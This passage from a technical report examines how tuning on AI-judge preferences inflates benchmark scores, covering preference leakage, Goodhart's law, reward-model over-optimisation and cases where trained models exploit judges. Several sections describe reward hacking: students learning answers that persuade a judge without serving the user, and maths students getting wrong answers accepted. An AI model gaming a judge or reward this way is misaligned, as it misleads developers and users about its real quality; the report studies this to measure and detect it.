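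*LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023), the paper usually cited for PairRM, describes an earlier ranker trained to prefer answers that resembled a reference answer. People wrote about 7% of the references, and ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote the rest. The model card lists that ranker as a previous version, so those percentages don't apply to PairRM.

ArmoRM is larger, with eight billion parameters, and better documented. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained it to predict 19 ratings, such as honesty and code readability. A small gating network then weights the ratings according to the prompt. The training ratings come from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total. GPT-4 rated the 240,000 from UltraFeedback, and 200 annotators in the United States rated the 35,000 from HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues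 do not say who labelled the other six datasets, though one, with 50,000 examples, has "LLM-as-a-judge dataset" in its title. The gating network had more human input. Of its roughly one million training pairs, at least 287,000 came from human-labelled collections and 340,000 from UltraFeedback.

| Training labels | From GPT-4 | From people |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | All | None |
| PairRM | One dataset of six, share unknown | Four datasets of six, share unknown |
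| ArmoRM, ratings | At least 41% | At least 6% |
| ArmoRM, gating network | About a third or more | At least 29% |

Wang and colleagues found that most of the 19 ratings rose strongly with verbosity. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, chosen so that the adjusted rating had zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback's answers. ArmoRM then scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, compared with 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo. Wang and colleagues suggested it as a cheaper replacement for GPT-4 in many labelling jobs. A developer who uses it this way still relies on GPT-4's preferences, since much of ArmoRM's training consisted of learning them.

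### Snorkel's Mistral-7B

In January 2024, Snorkel AI, a company that adapts language models for businesses, released one of the first models to raise its score on a judge benchmark this way. Snorkel started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and tuned it in three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote five answers to every prompt in a set of 20,000, PairRM ranked them, and Snorkel used DPO to train the model on the top and bottom answers. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, but Snorkel used none of its answers or scores.

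The original Mistral model had a win rate of 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and the tuned model reached 30.2%, a gain equivalent to about 160 rating points. Snorkel then generated 16 answers to each benchmark prompt with the tuned model and submitted the one PairRM ranked highest, which raised the win rate to 34.9%. With that result, the seven-billion-parameter model placed second to GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge.

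The final step did not change the model, so the last 4.6 percentage points came entirely from PairRM picking answers that GPT-4 Turbo preferred. PairRM could have raised the score by picking better answers, but Snorkel's model card warned that GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer answers and that PairRM might too. By April, the engineer Hoang Tran wrote in Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024) that both did favour length, and that this had encouraged the model to write longer answers.

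Snorkel had asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to adjust for length, and the adjustment cut its model's score from 34.9% to 30.0%. The same kind of adjustment raises the win rate of the original model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 14.7% to 17.1%, according to Meng and colleagues. Adjusting for length therefore shrinks the gain from tuning and selection by more than a third, from 20.2 percentage points to 12.9.

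Only part of that third is inflation, since people also like longer answers to some extent. The remaining 12.9 points may still include some inflation, because length is only one of the preferences that PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo might share.

### SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Length cannot explain Meng and colleagues' gains with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After SimPO training on PairRM's labels, the model's AlpacaEval answers were about 5% shorter, yet its length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 44.7%. That was higher than the win rates of Claude 3 Opus (40.5%) and Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.4%), which is nearly nine times the size of the tuned model. Its Arena-Hard score also rose by half, but its MT-Bench score barely changed under either judge.

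| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, GPT-4 | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 26.0 | 22.3 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 68.7 |
| DPO, PairRM labels | 40.3 | 32.6 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 49.8 |
| SimPO, PairRM labels | 44.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 50.7 |
| DPO, ArmoRM labels | 48.2 | 35.2 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 54.5 |
| SimPO, ArmoRM labels | 53.7 | 36.5 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 55.7 |

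Meng and colleagues attribute the flat MT-Bench results to the test itself. It has only 80 questions, the judge grades each answer alone, and small differences between methods may be chance. Grading answers alone probably matters a good deal. Suppose tuning raises the average grade of a model's answers by 0.1 points, and the gap between its grade and its rival's typically varies by 0.2 points from one question to the next. If the judge had to pick a winner, a win rate of 26% would rise to about 44%. But this explanation only holds if most contests are close. If the gap typically varied by a full point, the same change in win rate would imply a rise of half a point in the average grade, which should be visible on MT-Bench.

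The test can detect large changes. When Meng and colleagues started from a weaker model, Llama 3 base with only basic fine-tuning, SimPO raised the GPT-4 grade from 6.6 to 7.7. A ceiling near 8 doesn't explain the flat result either, because GPT-4 Turbo graded the same answers at least a point lower and its grades hardly moved.

Another possibility is that the tuned model got better in some categories and worse in others. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 13 to 19 points with all four of these recipes (last column of the table). Maths makes up an eighth of MT-Bench and coding another eighth, so wrong answers in those categories could cancel a gain in writing. This is a guess, but a breakdown of grades by category would test it.

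Either way, a flat MT-Bench score doesn't show that the gains on the other two benchmarks are inflated. GPT-4 models judge all three, so the disagreement is between test formats and isn't direct evidence of how people would judge the models.

The maths scores better show what the win rate leaves out. After users complained, Meng and colleagues repeated the ArmoRM version with different learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the model, and tested maths and general knowledge under a new procedure. At half the original rate, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose 19 points to 44.6%, while the maths score fell only from 78.5 to 77.0. At the full rate, the win rate rose another nine points to 53.7%, but maths fell to 57.4 and general knowledge from 61.7 to 54.9. Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, a later model that they also entered in the arena, showed no such trade-off.

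### Why preference tuning leaves a low leakage score

Li and colleagues found a low preference leakage score for preference tuning, though one might expect a high score if this tuning passes on a judge's taste. They compared learning methods using Mistral-7B students, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as judges. For the DPO students, they first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers. They then sampled two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, had GPT-4o and Gemini label the pairs separately, and trained one student on each set of labels. A third method, which involved no training, placed four of a generator's prompts and answers before each question as examples for the student to follow.

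| Method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO on labels | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

Li and colleagues explain the low DPO score by analogy with research on data contamination, where training on pairs makes models less likely to memorise sensitive data. A simpler explanation is that a label carries much less information about the judge than an answer does about its generator, because an answer contains hundreds of words in the generator's own style and a label is a single choice between two answers that another model wrote. Two capable judges also agree on most pairs, so the students' training sets were probably mostly the same. Only the pairs on which GPT-4o and Gemini disagreed could have given the students different preferences.

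The same reasoning suggests that inflation can be high even when the leakage score is low, although this is an inference, not a finding of the experiment. Pairs on which the judges agree can still teach both students traits that judges like more than people do, and the leakage score cancels out any bias the judges share.

Suppose human voters would give a model a 30% win rate against a benchmark's baseline, both before tuning and after tuning on labels from either GPT-4o or Gemini. Suppose also that both tuned students pick up a habit that language-model judges favor and people are indifferent to, so that either judge now gives either student a 45% win rate. In a direct comparison, the students split the wins evenly under both judges, so the leakage score is zero even though each student has gained about 112 rating points on the benchmark and none with voters.

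A preference for longer answers is the best-documented candidate for such a habit, since GPT-4 Turbo, PairRM and most of ArmoRM's uncorrected ratings all show it. Li and colleagues' human comparison of their fine-tuned students also fits, because all three judges favoured GPT-4o's student over Llama's by more than people did. It is harder to say how much other habits contribute after adjusting for length.

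Tuning on preferences from a model made by a different company than the judge can raise these scores too. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B towards the preferences of the larger Gemma 2 9B. The small model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the large one scored them by the probability it assigned to each and by how often it would choose each in a multiple-choice question. Training then aligned the small model's rankings with the large model's. The small model's Arena-Hard score rose from 37.6 to 60.0, close to the larger model's 61.2, while its MT-Bench score rose only from 6.70 to 7.02. The Arena-Hard gain is unlikely to come from preferences peculiar to GPT-4. Some of it was probably real, because accuracy on GSM8K also rose, from 51.6% to 59.3%, and some may reflect preferences that the Gemma and GPT families share.

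### Feedback compared with a stronger teacher's answers

The leakage scores suggest that answers convey more of a judge's preferences than labels do, and an earlier experiment is consistent with this. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether open models had gained from AI feedback itself or only from exposure to a stronger model. Developers at the time often fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and then tuned on preferences from GPT-4, so the second step also introduced a stronger model.

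Sharma and colleagues compared training on GPT-4's preferences with training on its answers, using the same ShareGPT prompts for several base models. They fine-tuned one version of each model on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then used DPO to train it on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. They fine-tuned another version on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to AlpacaEval's prompts with those of text-davinci-003.

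Adding feedback after fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points for every base model except Llama 7B. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better in every case, and adding feedback after that improved the win rate little or not at all. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4 in every role.

GPT-4 wrote the training answers for one group, labelled the preferences for the other, and judged both. Sharma and colleagues chose this setup deliberately, and even used the same prompt template for labelling and judging, to give feedback its best chance. This makes the result more surprising, since training on a judge's verdicts should raise the scores that judge gives. The setup also means that the experiment measures which training method GPT-4 scores higher. A model trained on GPT-4's answers may have won because it learned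 more from them or because it came to write like the judge, and GPT-4's verdicts can't show which.

Their explanation is that feedback can only select from what the student already writes. In a toy model with 100 possible answers, they placed the teacher's typical answer near the 80th percentile of quality and the student's near the 40th. Imitating the teacher then beat learning from preferences, because the student's samples contained too few good answers to reinforce. The actual experiment eased this limit by including a teacher's answer in each pair. But the explanation fits the later success of SimPO, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct was a much stronger starting point and the best of its five answers may have been good enough to learn from.

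### Pipelines since 2025

Developers still use these reward models to label preferences, and some studies use the same model to evaluate the result. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) tuned a small Llama model on preferences derived from pairs of ArmoRM's ratings, then evaluated it on 128 prompts using five of ArmoRM's ratings, three of which had not been used in training. This is a reasonable test of whether the method copes with a change of preferences, which was its purpose. But all the ratings come from one model, and most of them rise with verbosity before correction, so a gain on a rating not used in training is weak evidence that people would prefer the tuned model's responses.

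Other studies use a single scorer to make comparisons fair. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compared a model's own answers with UltraFeedback's as training data. The researchers used PairRM to label the new pairs and to relabel UltraFeedback's, replacing GPT-4's choices, so that a difference in labellers could not affect the result. This also tuned every model in the comparison towards PairRM's preferences.

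Training on human preference labels can also produce high scores. *HelpSteer2-Preference* released preference annotations with human-written justifications and used them to train a reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning against that reward model brought a chat model to 85.0 on Arena-Hard. A large gain on a benchmark judged by GPT-4 therefore does not prove that the training labels came from GPT-4.

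More recently, developers have begun to use rubrics, written lists of criteria for a good answer. In October 2026, Snorkel AI's blog described rubrics as a common way to score models' outputs and as a source of reward in training. Explicit criteria may reduce the influence of a judge's taste. But if the same model applies the same rubric in training and in a benchmark, its misreading of any criterion will raise both the training reward and the benchmark score.

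## What happens when training keeps maximising a judge's score

Distillation and preference tuning usually end after a few passes over a fixed set of prompts, whereas reinforcement learning on a judge's score can continue for as long as the developer pays for it. The answers often improve early in training, but further training can keep raising the judge's score while people like the answers no more than before, or less.

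### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general principle is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

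Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional variant of Goodhart's law unavoidable with any inexact measure. If a score equals the true goal plus some error, choosing high scores also means choosing large errors. When Snorkel used PairRM to pick the best of 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, the winners would have included good answers and answers that PairRM overrated.

In the extremal variant, optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between score and quality no longer holds. For example, GPT-4's 85% agreement with human experts was measured on answers from ordinary chatbots. After thousands of training steps, a student may write answers unlike any of those, and nobody has checked how well GPT-4 grades them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens extremal errors to extrapolation and regressional errors to interpolation. Extremal errors are harder to foresee because behaviour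 can change abruptly.

Answer length illustrates the causal variant. Good answers are often long, partly because a knowledgeable model has more to write, so length predicts quality. But making a weak model write more doesn't give it knowledge. Added length without added knowledge may explain part of the rise in GPT-3.5 Turbo's Arena-Hard score when LMSYS asked it for more detail. Preference leakage may also partly be an example, if distillation copies a style that usually accompanies good answers without copying what makes them good.

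In the adversarial variant, a benchmark's designers want to know which chatbot people would prefer, but a developer may only want a high rank. A developer who knows which model is the judge can train on labels from a similar model, which makes the benchmark less informative for everyone else.

This effect is over-optimisation, which Lambert distinguishes from ordinary overfitting in *Lecture 9*, part of a course on training from human feedback. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an over-optimised model improves on the measure even for new examples, but the measure no longer tracks the goal. Keeping benchmark prompts out of the training data therefore gives little protection, because the judge applies the same preferences to every prompt.

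### A model of picking the best answer

A simple calculation shows how selection divides a gain between quality and bias. Suppose the judge's score for an answer is

J = H + B

where H is how much people like the answer and B is the judge's bias. Let H and B be independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and variance one, so that one unit is one standard deviation of human preference.

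We then draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest J. The variances add, so J has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the judge's score rises by an average of 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5.

The expected human preference for an answer with score J is

E[H | J] = J × Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(B))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so human preference rises by only about 1.25 and the other 1.25 is inflation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same formula to describe regressional errors, and interprets it as meaning that optimisation effort is divided between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances.

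| Answers to choose from | Gain in judge score | Gain in human preference | Human gain if people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Inflation grows as there are more answers to choose from, but it stays at half the gain in the judge's score, and people always end up with better answers than before. With a less biased judge, inflation is a smaller share of the gain. If the variance of B were a quarter of that of H, 80% of the gain in the judge's score would be a gain in human preference.

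The model can also show how much of the inflation a second judge would detect. Suppose half of the variance of B is a bias that both judges share and half is specific to the first judge, and that the second judge's own specific bias is independent of the first's. When the first judge picks the best of 16, its score for the winner rises by 2.5 and true quality rises by 1.25, while the second judge's score rises by about 1.87. Checking with the second judge would therefore expose only half of the inflation.

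The calculation depends heavily on the normal distribution, in which huge errors almost never occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum with other distributions. With normal errors, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores, so selecting harder yields worse answers. This suggests that average accuracy is the wrong way to assess a judge that a student will train against. Two judges may agree with people equally often on ordinary answers, but if one occasionally makes enormous mistakes, long training is much more likely to find them.

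### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes during optimisation, which required far more judgments than people could supply. In place of people, they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the rest. They then optimised a student model's answers against a proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold score.

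They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the student itself doesn't change. It writes n answers, and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the student. To put both on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the starting model's:

d = √KL, where KL = average of log [π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)]

The ratio is the same one used in the DPO loss, and the average is over answers from the optimised model. For best-of-n, the exact formula is KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. Since d = √KL, picking the best of 16 answers gives d = 1.35, and the best of 1,000 gives d = 2.43.

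Two short formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting model, in standard deviations of the gold score. α sets how steeply the gain rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers and gains one standard deviation. Picking the best of about 24 million would gain nothing over a random answer. The reinforcement learning curve bends more gently, because log d grows more slowly than d. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues note that this formula probably fails very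 close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

They interpret the two parameters using the variants above. Regressional error makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy's own score, since part of every gain is noise. Extremal error is mostly responsible for β, because the proxy becomes less reliable as the answers move further from those it learned from. The selection model supports the first half of this interpretation. Human preference in that model rises by 0.92 per unit of d at n = 16 and by 0.94 at n = 1,000, so the line is almost straight, as it would be if β were zero. Something other than independent, normally distributed noise must therefore cause the fall.

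The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good, because Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training the proxies on more data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they did hardly better than chance. A larger student gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Penalising distance from the starting model during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

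*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once as optimisation of a proxy intensifies. This gives a theoretical reason for the reward curve's simple shape.

Inflation begins much earlier than over-optimisation, which starts when the gold score peaks. In these experiments, the proxy's score pulled ahead of the gold score while both were still rising. People can therefore judge a student to be better than its starting model even though its score is inflated, and stopping training at the peak would not remove the inflation.

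Later work connects the position of the peak to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and proxies built from Qwen3 models. They found that the true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more true gain and risks a loss. More data raises this ceiling very slowly. Taken literally, the formula means that doubling the ceiling requires raising M to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to choosing among normally distributed draws with noisy feedback, which is close to the selection model above.

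In both studies, the gold model is right by definition, and the proxy errs because it copies the gold model imperfectly. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. This omission matters a great deal for judge benchmarks, because if GPT-4 supplies the labels, more data makes the proxy a better copy of GPT-4, but the difference between GPT-4 and people remains.

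### Noisy and consistent feedback

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), from the Stanford group behind AlpacaEval, compared over-optimisation under human and simulated feedback. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 demonstrations, then collected preferences between pairs of its answers from crowd workers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated annotators. The pool combined GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 with different prompts, and the researchers randomly flipped a quarter of the pool's training labels to imitate human inconsistency.

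They trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimised answers against it increasingly strongly, using reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling, and fine-tuning on best-of-n winners. At each stage they measured the win rate against text-davinci-003, using the same kind of annotator that supplied the labels. For the pool, they left out the random flips when measuring the win rate.

With human feedback, the win rate rose and then fell. The same happened with the noisy pool, but with the single GPT-4 prompt the win rate kept rising. GPT-4 also rated picking the best of 1,024 answers much higher than reinforcement learning, whereas people preferred the model trained by reinforcement learning.

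Dubois and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to consistency. A single annotation differed from the majority of others from the same source 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy pool and 10% for GPT-4. A reward model can learn GPT-4's consistent preferences quite accurately, which leaves fewer errors for optimisation to exploit. Tests on best-of-n sampling support this explanation. The pool of 13 produced no over-optimisation without the random flips, but the single GPT-4 prompt did once flips were added. Of the flip rates they tried, 25% was the lowest that caused a fall, and 17.5% was not enough.

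The rising GPT-4 curve is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the final verdicts. A reward model can differ from the source of its labels, and that source can differ from human preference. The experiment could detect only the first difference. A developer who trains on GPT-4's preferences and then checks the result on AlpacaEval has the same problem.

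The study partly checked the second gap, because crowd workers also compared some of the students trained on simulated labels with text-davinci-003. When the simulated pool judged, reinforcement learning on the pool's own labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%, or about 72 rating points. When the crowd workers judged, the win rate went from 44% to 43%. By this report's definition, nearly all of the gain was inflation. Sampling error could hide a human gain of a few percentage points, but probably not one of ten.

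The student trained on GPT-4's cleaner labels scored higher with human judges, at 50%, and the one trained on human labels reached 55%. Simulated feedback can therefore produce real improvement as well as inflated scores. But these numbers come from 16 crowd workers who judged responses to simple instructions and clearly preferred long answers, so they provide a human reference point but can't replace arena votes.

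### Reasoning judges and Arena-Hard v2

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, March 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with modern judges. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained smaller judges, built from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, to reproduce those grades.

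The smaller judges were either non-reasoning judges (1.7 to 14 billion parameters), which output a grade immediately, or reasoning judges (up to 8 billion parameters), which wrote out an assessment first. The reasoning judges learned to do this by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning. A round of reinforcement learning then mostly taught them to keep to the required format.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three students: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. In each step, the student generated eight answers to a prompt, and the algorithm made the answers with above-average grades more likely. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge had no direct role in training, but it graded the students' answers to 1,000 new prompts as training progressed.

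With non-reasoning judges, the result resembled Gao and colleagues' curves. Most students eventually received the top grade of 9 from the judge they trained on, while the reference judge's grades rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but the fall happened with judges of every size. Penalising distance from the starting model did not prevent the fall when the team tried it with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

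A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of whether training would exploit it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, the non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, and the reasoning judge with four billion scored 85.9. Yet training exploited the non-reasoning judge and did not exploit the reasoning judge in the same way. Giving the larger judge a rubric for each prompt, written by the reference judge, raised its agreement to 89.7, but reference grades still fell for the models trained against it.

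Students trained on the four- and eight-billion-parameter reasoning judges also scored highly with the reference judge, a stronger model that did not grade them during training. Their reference grades climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. But Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama student and found that they persuaded the judge without serving the user. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions to guard against such answers did not stop it from giving them high grades.

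The researchers then tested the Llama student on Arena-Hard v2, the successor to the benchmark described earlier. The new version has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers. They also tested a second Llama student, trained on a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers instead of grading each answer separately. The table gives the scores in percent. The scores with style control adjust for length and formatting.

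| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts | Creative, no style control | Hard, no style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 80.8 |
| Llama 8B, pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 | 99.2 | 97.2 |
| Llama 8B, grading judge | 89.6 | 39.1 | 85.6 | 34.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 | 31.8 | 8.7 |

With style control, the student of the pairwise judge ranked second to o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models, on both sets of prompts. The 95% intervals extend roughly two points either way, so the student and o3 were practically level. GPT-4.1 rated the student's answers well above its own. Nemotron, a model from the same Llama generation and nearly nine times as large, scored far lower. Style control lowered the student's scores by 8 and 11 points but left it near the top, so its high scores were mostly not due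 to length or formatting.

This result differs from the earlier ones because the exploit carried over to GPT-4.1, which had no role in training. The first Llama student had learned from a judge that graded answers one at a time, whereas Arena-Hard compares pairs of answers and uses different prompts. In terms of the three-part split of a judge's score, at least some of what these students learned was therefore a bias that several judges share. The preference leakage score cancels out such a bias, and a developer who used GPT-4.1 to check for over-optimisation would have concluded that there was none.

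It is less clear how widely judges share this weakness. The reference judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so the exploit may depend on something OpenAI's models have in common. Arena-Hard v2 can also use Google's Gemini 2.5 as its judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 for stability and report no scores from Gemini. A test with Gemini would show whether the exploit also works on another company's judge.

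The study collected no human votes either, so nobody can calculate the size of the inflation. Arena voters would very probably have ranked these students far below o3 because the answers did not help the user, but this is an inference from the researchers' reading of the answers.

The result also depended on particular conditions. The two Qwen students did not reach similar scores on Arena-Hard. The familiar rise and fall occurred with reasoning judges that had not imitated the reference judge's written reasoning, and with the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters. Students trained with judges that wrote shorter assessments received lower reference grades. Using an unmodified Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge brought only limited improvement.

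These conditions fit the idea of two gaps, one between the training judge and the reference judge, and another between the reference judge and people. A non-reasoning judge is a flawed copy of the reference judge. When training exploits those flaws, the reference grade falls, so the developer can at least see that something is wrong. A reasoning judge trained on the reference judge's own reasoning is a much closer copy, so an answer that it wrongly scores highly is likely to get a high score from the reference judge too. Improving the copy closed the first gap and moved the exploitation into the second, where no model in the experiment could detect it. On this reading, better imitation of a strong judge can make inflation harder to notice.

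In 2022, Gao and colleagues wrote that their models were not capable enough to actively manipulate a proxy, and that their curves might no longer fit once models could do so. The slow climb and then sudden jump in the reference grade does not look like either of their formulas. This can happen without the student intending to deceive, because reinforcement learning repeats whatever earns reward.

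### Which flaws training finds

Researchers can check answers without relying on another judge when the correct answers are known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models, the students, on school maths problems, with judges that saw the student's solution but not the correct answer. Across 12 combinations of student and judge, no student's average accuracy on new problems rose more than four percentage points above its starting value. The judge accepted a larger share of the student's answers after training in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded that share.

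The table shows results for the smaller student, which has half a billion parameters, when trained with three judges from one family. It solved 33% of the test problems before training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Student's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
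| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Accuracy showed no clear early rise here, unlike in Gao and colleagues' curves. Wang describes the pattern as the exploitation of errors the judge made from the start. The judge's errors explain why the larger student, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not improve, since rewarding correct answers directly raised its accuracy by 5.4 points. The smaller student made no detectable progress even with correct rewards.

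Larger judges were harder to fool in Wang's experiment, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that size gave no lasting protection. But most of Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, while Liu and colleagues' lasted up to 1,200, so a large judge may take longer to exploit. Wang's judges also had no information about a reference judge's preferences and assessed only whether a solution was correct.

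A student can exploit a judge's mistake only if its answers happen to trigger that mistake, so the judge's error rate alone does not predict which mistakes training will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested a prediction that also uses the student's behaviour before training. For each known type of flaw, they multiplied how often the untrained student wrote answers with that flaw by how often the judge wrongly accepted them. They predicted that training would first exploit the flaw with the highest product.

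Training exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The product of the judge's error rate and the student's habits correctly predicted which flaw would be exploited first in all 12, while the error rate alone did so in six and the student's habits alone in two. Lyu and colleagues also did six runs with pairs of flaws chosen so that the product disagreed with one of the two simpler predictors. They recorded their predictions in advance, and all six were correct. The same judge can therefore be safe for one student and exploitable for another, so testing the judge alone will not show whether it is safe for a particular student.

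The evidence covers one student model with 1.5 billion parameters working on maths problems. The flawed answers were so rare in its natural output that the researchers had to plant them in its earlier training data. The method can rank only flaws that somebody has already listed, whereas Liu and colleagues' student models developed theirs after hundreds of steps of training on open-ended prompts.

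## Documented cases: benchmark scores set against human votes

People in the arena also voted on several models that did well on GPT-4-judged benchmarks in 2023 and 2024. Three well-known ones, Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct and Starling-7B-alpha, have both a benchmark score and an arena rating from before and after their tuning. Zephyr-7B-beta, Phi-3-mini and Llama-2-70B-chat have no arena rating from before their tuning, so we can only check whether the judge and the voters ranked each of them the same way against another finished model. This is weaker evidence, because the judge may have misjudged the other model.

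### Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO

In September 2024, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO. The model wrote up to five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and ArmoRM supplied the preferences among them. Meng, Xia and Chen report in *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* that training took about 100 minutes on eight GPUs. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 40.8% to 59.1%.

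The link to the judge is indirect. GPT-4 wrote none of the training answers, and its preferences affected training only through ArmoRM, which was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings. Meng and colleagues relied only on automated metrics during development, so GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts also helped them choose which version to release. But the three learning rates they report gave win rates between 71.0% and 72.4%, so this choice can't have added much. DPO on the same labels reached 67.8% on AlpacaEval 2 and 58.9% on Arena-Hard, which suggests that most of the gain came from the labels and not from SimPO.

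Meng and colleagues then entered the model in the arena to test it with users, and voters did see an improvement. By 16 September 2024 it ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original Gemma, and first among models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

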